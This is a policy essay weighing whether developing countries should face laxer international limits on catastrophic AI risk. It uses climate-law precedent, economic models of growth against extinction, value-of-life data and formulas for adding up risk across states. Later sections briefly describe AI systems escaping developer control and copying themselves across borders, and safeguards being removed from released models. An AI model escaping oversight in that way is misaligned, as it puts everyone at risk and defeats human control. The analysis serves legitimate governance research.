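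These criteria can conflict, much as contribution and capability did in climate law. India's income per person is low, but it has many software engineers and a national supercomputing programme. Its duties would be light if based on income but fairly heavy if based on technology. The contributors partly avoid this problem by making "technologically leading developers" responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. Under this rule, unlike Kyoto's fixed list, an Indian company that reached the frontier would presumably acquire the same responsibility as an American one.

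A laxer limit would be inconsistent with the rest of the proposal. The World Internet Conference's contributors regret that countries have not agreed on common red lines, partly because the resulting differences between national thresholds raise costs for latecomers. They also warn of a "barrel effect", in which a regulatory gap in one country grows into a risk for the whole world. The term refers to a wooden barrel, which holds water only up to its shortest stave.

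Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, that a state's duties should depend on its means. They cite CBDR as an example of international law tying duties to ability. Their main comparison is with social and economic rights: the law should not expect a poor state to provide as much healthcare or social security as a rich one, because it cannot. The comparison works well for duties that cost money, such as running an inspectorate, but less well for duties not to do something. A government that cannot afford a hospital can usually still forbid a company to release a dangerous model, although it may need outside help to identify which models are dangerous.

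*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), by Abungu, Malonza and Adan of the ILINA Program, an African research group, makes a more specific proposal. It concerns companies in countries such as India and Singapore that fine-tune powerful open-source models, or train them further for their own purposes. Fine-tuning could produce a model as capable as the original and more dangerous. Abungu and colleagues want these companies to assess the risks and report problems to a government agency. Because the companies have limited resources, their assessments could at first be "less exacting and demanding" than those of the large AI developers.

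A lighter duty of this kind can raise the level of risk even if the official limit stays the same. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten fine-tuned models are too dangerous to release. A full assessment might catch nine of them and let one through, while a cheaper assessment might catch only six and let four through. Abungu and colleagues would reduce this problem with stricter rules for the most capable models. If a fine-tuned model matches or exceeds existing foundation models, it should have built-in monitoring and a controlled release, and if the assessment reveals severe risk or great uncertainty, the developer should need official approval. They concede that all this depends on well-resourced government bodies, which most developing countries have lacked.

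Some critics of uniform rules ask for better protection rather than an easier test. The Global Network Initiative's *Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* recounts a discussion in which speakers objected that developers often design safety benchmarks in isolation and impose them everywhere. Such benchmarks protect people in developing countries less well. For example, testers who check only in English whether a model will explain how to make a weapon may never learn that it does so readily in Hausa. Nigeria would need a different test to be as safe as Britain under the same limit.

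### The climate precedent in academic work

Abungu and colleagues mainly use CBDR to show that developing countries can shape international rules even when they seem to be bystanders. Their main example is India at the 2015 Paris climate summit. India was the world's third-largest emitter and still depended on coal to reduce poverty. Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that developing countries needed room to grow within the remaining "carbon space" and that rich countries should make the deepest cuts. India wanted the distinction between rich and developing countries to run throughout the agreement. The final text kept CBDR, and Abungu and colleagues have no doubt that pressure from India and its allies made a big difference.

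It probably did, but India was not pushing alone. The United States and China had already endorsed CBDR, "in light of different national circumstances", in a joint announcement in November 2014, and the Paris text uses almost the same words. The two largest emitters had therefore accepted the core of the compromise a year before the summit. Developing countries may have less leverage over frontier AI, because the two main host states have not agreed on a similar formula.

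Their examples also include medicines, for which developing countries did obtain a looser rule. A 1990s trade agreement required countries to protect patents for at least 20 years, which helped to keep HIV drugs expensive. African governments led a campaign to put public health first. In 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license local companies to make patented drugs without the owner's consent, and in 2003 they allowed countries without factories to import such copies. This is a precedent for relaxing a global rule to help poorer people, but patent holders lost some sales as a result, whereas a looser limit on catastrophic risk could kill bystanders.

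*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) draws the climate analogy more directly. It examines whether AI safety is a global public good, meaning something that everyone in the world can enjoy without using it up, such as clean air. Its 16 authors work at institutions in several countries, including Britain and China, and do not necessarily agree with every point. The paper argues that developing nations may reasonably fear that safety requirements will slow their access to AI and its economic benefits. In climate talks, a similar fear that emission limits would hold back industry led to CBDR.

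The comparison leaves out half of the original argument, since developing countries also objected that others had caused most of the warming. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar point elsewhere when they observe that most AI risks may originate in a few countries while the consequences affect everyone. They also report that scholars of colonialism criticize apparently neutral language about global goods because it can impose "uniform responsibility for an unequally-created problem" and let the most powerful states dictate policy.

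The paper argues that developing nations cannot rely on the promise that safe AI will eventually make every country so much richer that the distribution of costs hardly matters. If they have no part in AI development and safety rules now, they may miss both the early benefits and the later decisions. This is a strong argument for giving them access and a voice, but it supports a laxer limit only if safety rules are what keep poorer countries from the benefits. At present, the lack of chips, electricity and trained people seems a much bigger obstacle.

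### The missing demand for a laxer limit

None of these coalitions, governments or researchers appears to have asked for a higher limit on catastrophic risk in developing states. The table sorts their main requests into the other three kinds.

| Who | Lighter duty | Money and access | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Justice Forum | None | Public funding, a "CERN for AI" | Participation of affected communities |
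| G77 | Possibly, through attention to "capacities" | Finance, training, technology transfer | Talks led by governments |
| South Centre | Possibly, through room for local approaches | Global Fund, technology transfer | A part in setting safety standards |
| BRICS | Possibly, through national frameworks | Open-source AI, shared technology | Governance led by the UN |
| Government of India | None | Wider access to AI resources | Joint influence on safety standards |
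| World Internet Conference | Obligations that depend on capacity | Development funds, technology transfer | Hearings on major decisions |
| Abungu and colleagues | Simpler assessments at first for fine-tuners | None | Inclusion in talks from the start |
| Blomquist and colleagues | Raised as a research question | Help with building capacity | Inclusive governance |

The research question in the table nearly raises the issue of different limits. Blomquist and colleagues ask which minimum safety requirements the world must guarantee to prevent catastrophic accidents or misuse, and how these requirements vary between cultural, economic and political contexts. A lower minimum for poor countries would be a differentiated limit. But they also ask how to adapt safety protocols to different levels of development "without compromising their effectiveness", which suggests different methods of reaching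 the same level of safety.

Among governments, India has expressed perhaps the most relevant attitude. Its national AI guidelines of November 2025 include a principle called "Innovation over Restraint", which says that responsible innovation should take priority over caution if other things are equal. This suggests a fairly high tolerance for risk. However, the guidelines are domestic policy for AI in general, and other things are plainly not equal when one option could kill millions of people.

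The strongest statement of the view is a warning about what developing countries might do. Abungu and colleagues suggest that if these countries come to see highly capable AI as crucial for their development, they might support "less strenuous international rules" so that AI can advance faster, and relax their own data protection and labour laws to attract developers. The three researchers think this would make a catastrophe more likely, and they want governments in the South to hear about the dangers before they adopt this position. Even this hypothetical demand is not quite for a differentiated limit, because these rules would also apply to developers in California.

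Their evidence that the idea is spreading consists of national AI strategies, new government agencies and a 2018 report that urged African countries to adopt AI for growth. These show enthusiasm for using AI in farming, clinics and banks, which a country can do with systems far below any plausible limit on catastrophic risk.

Governments have not asked for a higher limit for themselves, but this is only weak evidence that they would reject one. No international ceiling exists yet, so no state needs an exemption. In climate talks, arguments over who should be exempt became serious once negotiators were discussing binding cuts. A government with a promising AI industry might ask for a higher limit when it first sees a draft treaty that would restrict it.

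## Different risk tolerances for poorer states

No government or coalition has set out a full argument for letting poorer states run a higher risk of catastrophe, but one can build it from four premises:

1. How much risk is acceptable depends on how much people stand to gain.
2. The same gain is worth more to poorer people.
3. A state may decide which risks its own people run.
4. Rich states took comparable risks while they were industrialising, so they cannot fairly forbid others to do the same.

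If bigger gains justify bigger risks, and the same gain means more to poorer people, then poorer people should have a higher risk tolerance. A higher tolerance does not by itself entitle them to a higher risk limit, so that entitlement would have to rest on the premises about self-government and history.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models the trade-off between gains and risk mathematically. He imagines an AI system that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner who cares about all people equally decides how long to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

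To value life in the model, Jones starts from about $250,000 for a year of life in the United States, where the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption. This ratio, which he calls v, rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does them less good. The planner should keep the system running as long as the yearly risk multiplied by v is smaller than the yearly growth. With a 1 percent risk and 10 percent growth, the planner should stop when v reaches 10.

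How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. Under log utility, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, whether from $2,000 to $4,000 or from $40,000 to $80,000. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a maximum, however much money a person has.

| Risk aversion | Years the planner runs the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
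|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

Jones made up the 1 percent figure for illustration, and the results are very sensitive to it. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner never turns the system on, because the expected loss is 2 percent of six years' consumption, or 12 percent of a year's consumption, and the growth is only 10 percent.

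In a second model, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The highest acceptable risk is 35 percent if utility is nearly logarithmic, but 4.9 percent if risk aversion is 2. Economists have not settled on the right value for risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, try values from 0.7 to 2, a range they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. They also warn that hardly anyone has applied such formulas to extinction.

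It is easy to agree that acceptable risk depends on the benefit, but a regulator cannot set a limit from that premise alone. Two economists who agree on every fact about an AI system could still differ sevenfold on how much risk it justifies.

### A one-step gamble for rich and poor

Jones's planner starts from the consumption of an average American. Jones remarks that people in the poorest countries, and low-income people in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for a much higher standard of living. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper on AI and financial markets, separates this effect from risk aversion, since people who consume more have more to lose even if everyone is equally risk-averse.

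A one-step version of the model shows how much difference poverty makes. Suppose a single gamble will either kill everyone in a population, with probability p, or permanently double their consumption. Under log utility, one can measure wellbeing on a scale where death is zero and a person's present wellbeing equals v. Doubling consumption then adds ln 2, which is about 0.69. The gamble is worth taking if

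(1 − p) × (v + ln 2) ≥ v,

so p can be at most ln 2 / (v + ln 2).

A rich population with a v of 6 could accept a risk of 0.69 / 6.69, or about 10 percent. Suppose another population consumes one-twentieth as much, about $2,000 per person a year. Under log utility, its v is lower by ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. That leaves a v of about 3, so it could accept a risk of 0.69 / 3.69, or about 19 percent.

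These figures are outputs of a toy model, not proposed limits. No reasonable regulator would permit a 10 percent chance of killing everyone in a country. The more useful result is that the poor population accepts roughly twice the risk for the same proportional gain.

A factor of two can change a close decision. An American planner would never turn on the system with 10 percent growth and a 2 percent yearly risk. A planner for the poor population would run it for 20 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for making people about seven times as rich if they survive. Both planners would be reasoning correctly from the same formula, but if the system puts both populations at risk, they can't both get the decision they want.

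### How the value of life changes with income

The factor of two comes from log utility, and real people may not behave as log utility predicts. Higher risk aversion would seem to widen the gap between rich and poor further, but it makes the model give implausible results. If risk aversion is 2 and v is 6 for the average American, then v reaches zero at one-seventh of American consumption, about $5,700 a year, and is negative below that. The formula therefore implies that billions of people would be better off dead, which is a good reason to distrust it at low incomes.

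It is better to look at how much people in poor countries value their safety. Economists usually ask how much money people would give up to reduce a small risk of death, and scale the answer up to one life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $1 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

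The value of a statistical life is much lower in poor countries. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) gives averages of $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones. People in poor countries have much less money to spend on avoiding danger, so the lower figure doesn't show that they mind it less. Risk tolerance depends on whether the value of life falls faster than income. If people with one-twentieth of the income put one-twentieth of the dollar value on their lives, v is the same for both groups, and both would accept the same risk for a doubling of consumption.

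That seems close to the truth. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) found that in lower-income nations the value of life rises by about 1 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Log utility predicts about 1.3 percent for people with a v of 3. In richer countries the estimate was only 0.55 percent, which would mean v falls as people get richer, the opposite of what Jones's model assumes.

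The data are sparse, though. In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) found just 26 studies for the 172 countries that had recently been poor or middle-income, and several of the studies had serious limitations. They also concern small personal risks, and someone's views on road accidents may not reveal much about their views on the death of everyone they know.

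Poverty still matters if the gain is a fixed sum of money. An extra $1,000 a year is 50 percent more for someone who lives on $2,000, but only 2.5 percent more for someone who lives on $40,000. The table applies the one-step formula to three gains, replacing ln 2 with the logarithm of the factor by which consumption rises. The last column shows the results if poor people also value their lives at six years' consumption.

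| Permanent gain | Rich (v = 6) | Poor (v = 3) | Poor (v = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption doubles | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Consumption rises by 20% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| $1,000 more a year | 0.4% | 12% | 6% |

The premise that the same gain is worth more to the poor is therefore very plausible for equal sums of money but doubtful for equal percentages. Supporters of a laxer limit need to say which kind of gain they expect AI to bring.

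### The 1995 dispute over the value of life

Governments have already fought over whether international policy should value lives by income. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel, was preparing its second major report. The economist David Pearce and his colleagues had written a chapter that estimated the monetary cost of the damage from global warming, including deaths. The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that they valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. At those values, fifteen deaths in a poorer country would count the same as one death in one of the richest.

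In March of that year India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to his counterparts in other governments, calling these calculations "absurd and discriminatory". In the letter, which appears in the Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, he demanded that harm to people count equally wherever they live. The institute, a pressure group in London, also saw a practical danger in the calculations. The chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output, while preventing it would cost more than 2 percent. Higher values for lives in poor countries could have raised the estimated damage above the cost of prevention.

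At a meeting in Geneva in July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary of the chapter. They wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one. David Pearce refused to revise the work and called the dispute "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". His stronger arguments were that a common value might be legitimate but the IPCC had not asked for one, and that using the average would not change the overall conclusions much. The economists were not all from rich countries. India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995) names R. K. Pachauri, of an Indian research institute, as one of them.

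The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, which governments finally accepted, acknowledges that there was "no consensus" on how to value lives across countries. It also explains that valuing every life at the world average could leave total damage unchanged but would greatly increase developing countries' share of it, while using the rich countries' value for everyone would multiply the total several times.

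Six years later, the panel's next report was closer to Nath's position. In *The Use of Average Damages*, the IPCC notes that many analysts consider it unacceptable to value lives differently in a policy that the international community decides together. They use an average value instead, which one study put at about 1 million euros per life. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes this as a recommendation to treat all human beings as equal.

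A supporter of differentiated AI limits could agree with Nath, who objected to a calculation in which low incomes in India made it cheaper for other countries to go on harming Indians. His objection would not apply if India's own government chose a riskier technology because Indians wanted its benefits, since nobody would be discounting their lives for someone else's convenience. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Equity, transferability and global application* (2026), a note on safety appraisal by a British charity, makes almost the same distinction. It finds local values usually appropriate for decisions within a country, where the costs and benefits fall in the same economy, but rejects lower values for poorer countries in decisions that cross borders.

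The dispute does not refute the idea that poorer people may accept more risk for themselves, but it is a strong reason against an international body setting a laxer limit for poor states on the ground that their citizens' lives are worth less money.

### Whether poorer countries would get the benefit

The worked example assumed that AI would double consumption in both populations, but economists are less hopeful about poor countries. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) cites a World Economic Forum survey of more than 60 chief economists, conducted at the end of 2023. Nearly all expected AI to raise productivity in high-income countries within five years, but only half expected this in low-income ones.

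Poverty raises the risk a population should accept, but smaller gains quickly cancel this effect. If the rich population's consumption doubles but the poor population's rises by only 20 percent, the poor should accept a risk of about 6 percent and the rich about 10 percent. Even with a v of 3, the poor population's consumption must rise by at least 41 percent for it to tolerate as much risk as a rich population whose consumption doubles.

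*Hedging the Singularity* models an economy in which AI causes enormous growth but shifts much of the consumption from households to the owners of AI. Ordinary people could miss out on the gains, but the government can tax the owners to compensate everyone else. That would be harder for a poor country's government if most of the owners lived in California.

#### Longer lives

AI could also help people live longer, which would change how poverty affects the acceptable risk. When Jones assumes that AI halves death rates as well as speeding up growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with a risk aversion of 2, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does.

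In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that an AI far more capable than humans could extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. People in poor countries tend to have fewer years left, even though they are younger on average. For a population with 30 years left, the threshold would be 98 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the thresholds would be 33 percent for people with 40 years left and 40 percent for those with 30. The poorer population has a higher risk tolerance in both cases, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what AI will do.

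Bostrom concludes that people who are poor, old or sick should prefer an earlier launch, other things equal, and that giving priority to the worst-off would favour moving faster. However, he is discussing a single launch for the whole world, so his argument would loosen the limit for everyone and gives no reason for Malawi to have a different limit from France.

#### Using AI and training it

A country can benefit from AI without training frontier models. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, report that image-recognition tools for detecting pests have saved small farmers in Tanzania $100 million. They also expect AI to help with medical diagnosis in rural India, where there is less than one doctor per 1,000 patients. A risk limit on frontier AI would not restrict the pest-detection tools.

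LaForge writes that developing countries worry more about "missed use", or losing the benefits of AI in farming, health and education, than about misuse. But only the extra gain from developing a dangerous system at home counts in favor of a laxer limit. Suppose a poor country could double its consumption by using permitted foreign systems, and a riskier system of its own would add another 5 percent. If v starts at 3, the doubling raises it to about 3.7, and the extra 5 percent would justify a risk of about 1.3 percent.

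Access to foreign systems is not guaranteed. When American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend models, a hospital in Nairobi that relied on one of them would have had no say. A government could reasonably pay something for independence. But independence is a kind of insurance against a cut-off, so its value depends on how likely one is and whether another supplier could step in. A country can also run an open model on its own computers without needing the most powerful system available.

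#### Waiting and paying for safety

Even when developing AI now is better than never developing it, waiting until it is safer may be better still. Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first, but acknowledges that it may be best to delay until further work stops reducing the risk. If a poor country would accept a 19 percent risk today but could face 2 percent by waiting five years, it should usually wait.

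Poverty affects how much safety work is worth paying for. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American. Using Viscusi and Masterman's value of a statistical life for low-income countries, the figure is only about $1,070. A test that costs the same everywhere may therefore be worth paying for in the United States but too expensive for Malawi. If someone else paid for the test, though, Malawi would have no reason to prefer the risk.

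### Weaker defences against harm

Poorer countries are often less able to cope when something goes wrong. A cyberattack that shuts down the electricity grid does more damage where there are few engineers to repair it and hospitals have no backup generators. An engineered disease would spread further where clinics are scarce and vaccines arrive late. At the end of 2021, a year after rich countries began vaccinating, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

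Poorer states' greater vulnerability to accidents could reverse the argument for giving them a laxer limit. Suppose the same AI accident would kill 1 percent of the people in a rich country and 3 percent in a poor one. Even if the poor country tolerates twice the risk of death, it should permit only two-thirds of the accident probability that the rich country permits. If a limit covers only the probability of an accident, both countries would count as equally safe at the same probability, despite the difference in death rates.

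Weak defences matter a lot in lesser catastrophes, though not in Jones's model, where the only disaster kills everyone. Institutions can improve faster than incomes, so a poor country with good public health services might cope better than a richer one without them.

### Who accepts the risk

Little is known about how much AI risk people in poor countries would accept. In the most relevant survey, the 2021 World Risk Poll, distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries, as Anthony and colleagues report. This is evidence against the assumption that poorer people are keen to take risks with AI. But the poll preceded ChatGPT, and people who distrust AI may still tolerate some risk of catastrophe. Someone may distrust AI because a foreign company collects her data, for example, and still accept some danger for a cure for malaria. Other opinion polls have often found more enthusiasm for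 AI in countries such as China and Indonesia than in the United States. None of these polls asked people what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for a higher income.

A country's income does not show what its people want, as with the small islands that wanted a stricter climate goal. Governments would have to ask them, and some have little interest in the answer. A ruling family might gain prestige and money from a national AI company while farmers bore most of the risk. The family could not justify this by its own poverty, since its members may live as well as rich Americans.

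The 1984 disaster at Bhopal shows how badly a state can represent the people at risk. A pesticide plant owned mainly by the American company Union Carbide leaked poisonous gas and killed thousands of people, many of them in poor settlements nearby. India as a whole had good reasons to want pesticides, but that does not mean the plant's neighbours accepted the danger. After the leak, the Indian government gave itself the exclusive right to represent the victims in court, and in 1989 it settled their claims for $470 million, which many victims considered far too little.

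States sometimes have to make decisions that some citizens oppose, such as building a dam. A decision to accept more danger has more authority if people know about the risk, can vote the government out and will share in the gains. Without those conditions, a higher limit would mainly allow rulers to impose risk on their citizens.

The argument from poverty also has a consequence its supporters don't want. If low income justifies a higher risk limit, it should justify one for poor Americans too, as Jones's remark about them implies. Yet few people would let an AI company follow laxer safety rules in Mississippi than in Massachusetts because Mississippi is poorer. The usual view is that poor people should get higher incomes and the same protection as everyone else.

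People not yet born would be affected but cannot take part in any decision. The one-step version leaves them out. Jones's fuller model counts them, which can lower or raise the acceptable risk depending on what AI would do for them. With a risk aversion of 2, he finds a 7.1 percent risk of extinction acceptable in exchange for unlimited consumption. Giving more weight to the future lowers this to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy more of what matters. But if AI also halves death rates, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too.

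A national version of the calculation also leaves out foreigners. If a country of 20 million people takes a gamble that could kill 8 billion, then even if all its citizens consent, they are only 0.25% of the people at risk.

### The risks that rich states took

Nath's letter contains an early version of the complaint about history. He objected that economists treated the past impacts of industrialised countries as "water-under-the-bridge" while blaming developing countries for impacts that had not happened yet. Applied to AI, the complaint would be that Britain and the United States grew rich with dangerous mines, factories and chemicals, and now want others to develop under rules they never had to follow.

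Workers in nineteenth-century Britain faced dangers that the law would not allow today, and the country became stricter as it grew richer. This fits the idea that safety becomes more affordable as income rises. It is weaker evidence of what poor people choose, because many of those workers were children and most adults could not vote.

Most of the dangers of industrialisation were also much smaller than the ones a frontier AI limit would cover. The London smog of 1952 killed thousands, but it could not have killed everyone in India. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. States that tested them in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout across the world, and the American test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 made people in the Marshall Islands seriously ill. The United States owed the islanders compensation, but hardly anyone would say the harm gave them a right to conduct their own nuclear test.

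The risks that rich states took in the past give poorer states a fair claim to be free of hypocritical interference in dangers that are their own business, but those past risks do not make a danger to other people a country's own business. Similarly, if a man drove drunk for years without hitting anyone, his neighbours may resent his lectures on road safety, but they do not gain a right to drive drunk themselves.

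### Risks that stay inside one state

The case for different limits is strongest when the people who could die are the same people who would benefit and decide. Suppose a poor country wants AI to operate a large dam. The system would bring electricity to 5 million people who have none, but a failure could drown 20,000 people downstream, all of them citizens. Richer countries already have reliable electricity, so the same system would benefit them much less. The poor country could reasonably accept a somewhat higher chance of failure, provided that it has no safer way to get the power and that the people downstream have a real say and share in the benefits.

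How much higher a poorer state's risk limit can be depends mostly on the size of its gain. In the one-step model, a population with a v of 3 accepts about twice as much risk as one with a v of 6 for the same percentage gain. If v does not vary with income, poor and rich populations accept the same risk for that gain. A poor country would need about five times the percentage gain of a rich country to justify a limit of 1 in 10,000 when the rich country's limit is 1 in 100,000, or ten times if v is the same in both. A difference that large is plausible when a village gets its first electric light, but much less plausible when the gain comes from a slightly more powerful chatbot.

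A country needs no exemption to make this choice about its dam if the international agreement covers only catastrophes that could cross borders. National governments already decide how safe their dams, buses and hospitals should be, and they can do the same for the AI that runs them. An exemption would matter for a system that could help someone engineer a pandemic or that could escape human control, but that system would also put people in every other country at risk.

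## Indivisible risk

A pathogen designed with an AI system in Boston could reach Nairobi within days. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could copy itself to computers in any country with an internet connection. Such harm is indivisible, meaning that nobody can confine it to the state that accepted the risk. The main objection to a differentiated limit is that if a catastrophe would harm everyone, a state that accepts more risk accepts it for everyone. On this view, no state has the right to do that, so no state should have a higher limit, however much its own people would gain.

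Chinese and Western AI researchers who met in Venice in 2024 warned that loss of human control over AI, or its malicious use, could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", according to Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that places with weak regulation may inadvertently become sources of harm abroad. Well-governed states remain exposed because they share data flows, infrastructure and supply chains with the rest of the world.

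The premise about rights is harder to defend as it stands. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, concludes that states have an international obligation to address the threat from AI development, and that waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting too late. But a duty to address a danger does not require reducing it to zero. Every airliner that crosses a foreign city imposes a tiny risk on the people below, and hardly anyone thinks the flight violates their rights. If states could never impose risk on outsiders without their consent, France could not host a frontier developer even if the risk were only 1 in 100,000 a year.

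A better premise is that no state may create more risk than others could reasonably accept in return for the same freedom. Air travel works roughly this way. The European Union bans airlines it considers unsafe from its airspace, many of them from poor countries. Poverty may explain why an airline skipped its inspections, but it does not oblige people in Europe to accept the resulting risk.

### Adding up the risk

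Suppose that several host states each have some chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The world gets through the year safely only if every one of them does. If the risks are independent, the chance of a safe year is the product of the states' separate chances of safety. The total risk is therefore

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the yearly risk from state i, and ∏ means that the terms for all the states are multiplied together.

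Suppose three host states each limit their annual risk of catastrophe to 1 in 100,000, while a fourth runs the full 1 in 1,000 that its laxer limit allows. The chance of a year without catastrophe is 0.99999³ × 0.999, or about 0.99897, so the total annual risk is about 1 in 970. The fourth state accounts for 97 percent of it. If that state had the same limit as the others, the total would be 1 in 25,000, so its exemption raises everyone's risk about 26-fold. Over fifty years, the chance of catastrophe is about 5 percent with the exemption and 0.2 percent without it.

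A smaller exemption adds less risk. If the fourth state's limit is 1 in 10,000, the total risk is about 1 in 7,700, and 77 percent of it comes from that state.

If the catastrophe would kill a million people spread evenly across the world, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 amounts to an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If the state with the laxest risk limit is small, nearly all of those deaths would be in other countries.

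Adding risks works when they are this small but not when they are large, since three risks of 40 percent would add up to 120 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead adds hazards. A hazard is the monthly chance of catastrophe in a world that has so far escaped one. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent when H is 0.12.

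*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides such a hazard equally among three frontier companies. It uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, equivalent to a total hazard of about 1.39. With a third of that hazard, each company alone would create a 37 percent risk. If one company eliminated its own share, it would still face a 60 percent risk from the other two. These figures apply to the scenario and are not estimates of the actual risk.

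### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

The formula treats each state's risk as a separate gamble, which is misleading for some hazards because states' efforts to prevent harm can combine in different ways. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three rules for how individual contributions to a public good combine. Under the summation rule, the community gets the total of everyone's contributions, as when villagers carry buckets of water to a fire. Under the weakest-link rule, it gets only the smallest contribution, as when each farmer on a low island maintains one stretch of the dyke and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it.

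Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global problems in much the same way. Smallpox eradication depended on the weakest link, because the virus could have spread again from the last country that had it. A break in Sudan's long civil war may have been essential to that success, according to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Barrett has a separate category for mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do. A risk limit also belongs there, since its main purpose is to stop states from allowing certain things.

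Hirshleifer showed that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. A farmer who knows that his stretch of dyke is the lowest can't rely on his neighbours' work to keep him dry, so he has a reason to raise it. However, a state with a laxer AI limit might still gain enough from AI to accept the risk.

Blomquist and colleagues apply the three rules to different kinds of AI safety work. Shared standards for assessing systems need contributions from many countries. Basic monitoring has to exist wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, as with surveillance for new diseases. A breakthrough, such as a way to verify mathematically that a system is safe, could come from one place and help everyone. Sorting the hazards, though, is more useful for judging a laxer limit.

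| Hazard | Rule that fits best | What one laxer state does |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Sum of risks, close to weakest link if one state is much laxer | Raises the risk for everyone |
| Biological misuse | Weakest link | Gives attackers a system to use against anyone |
| Cyberattack | Sum, for ordinary attacks | Adds to the number of attacks, including those abroad |
| Released model weights | Weakest link, permanently | Undermines other states' restrictions |
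| Local harms | None, since each state's own effort counts | Endangers mainly its own people |

**Loss of control** fits the formula. If four states are equally careful, each contributes a quarter of the risk, and an improvement in any one of them helps equally. If one state is a hundred times laxer than the others, its decisions matter far more than theirs. The best-shot rule is also relevant, because a reliable method of control invented in one state could reduce the risk in all of them. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety work often also makes systems more capable, which gives rival states a reason not to share it.

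**Biological misuse** is closer to a pure weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help making a pathogen needs only one capable system that will provide it. If the systems in four states refuse and the one in a fifth doesn't, he will use the fifth. Stricter safeguards in the other four would hardly slow him down unless he could not get access to the fifth system or it was much less capable.

One country's lax limit can create a lasting risk for every country if it allows a developer to publish a model's weights. The government can tighten the limit later, but it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the expected harm from a model by a factor for exposure. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers and lower if the developer admits only trusted users.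 It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

Ordinary cyberattacks are numerous, and their costs add up. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then summing the results across types of attack. Their baseline, without AI, is about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a laxer state's systems enabled criminals to do 10 percent more damage, that would mean another $50 billion a year.

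Cyber risk is also more divisible than the risk from loss of control. An attacker often has to complete several steps in sequence, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. States with good defences can protect themselves to some extent, even if a foreign government is careless. The risk of an attack that disabled power grids in many countries at once would be less divisible, because a single lax AI supplier might be enough to make it possible.

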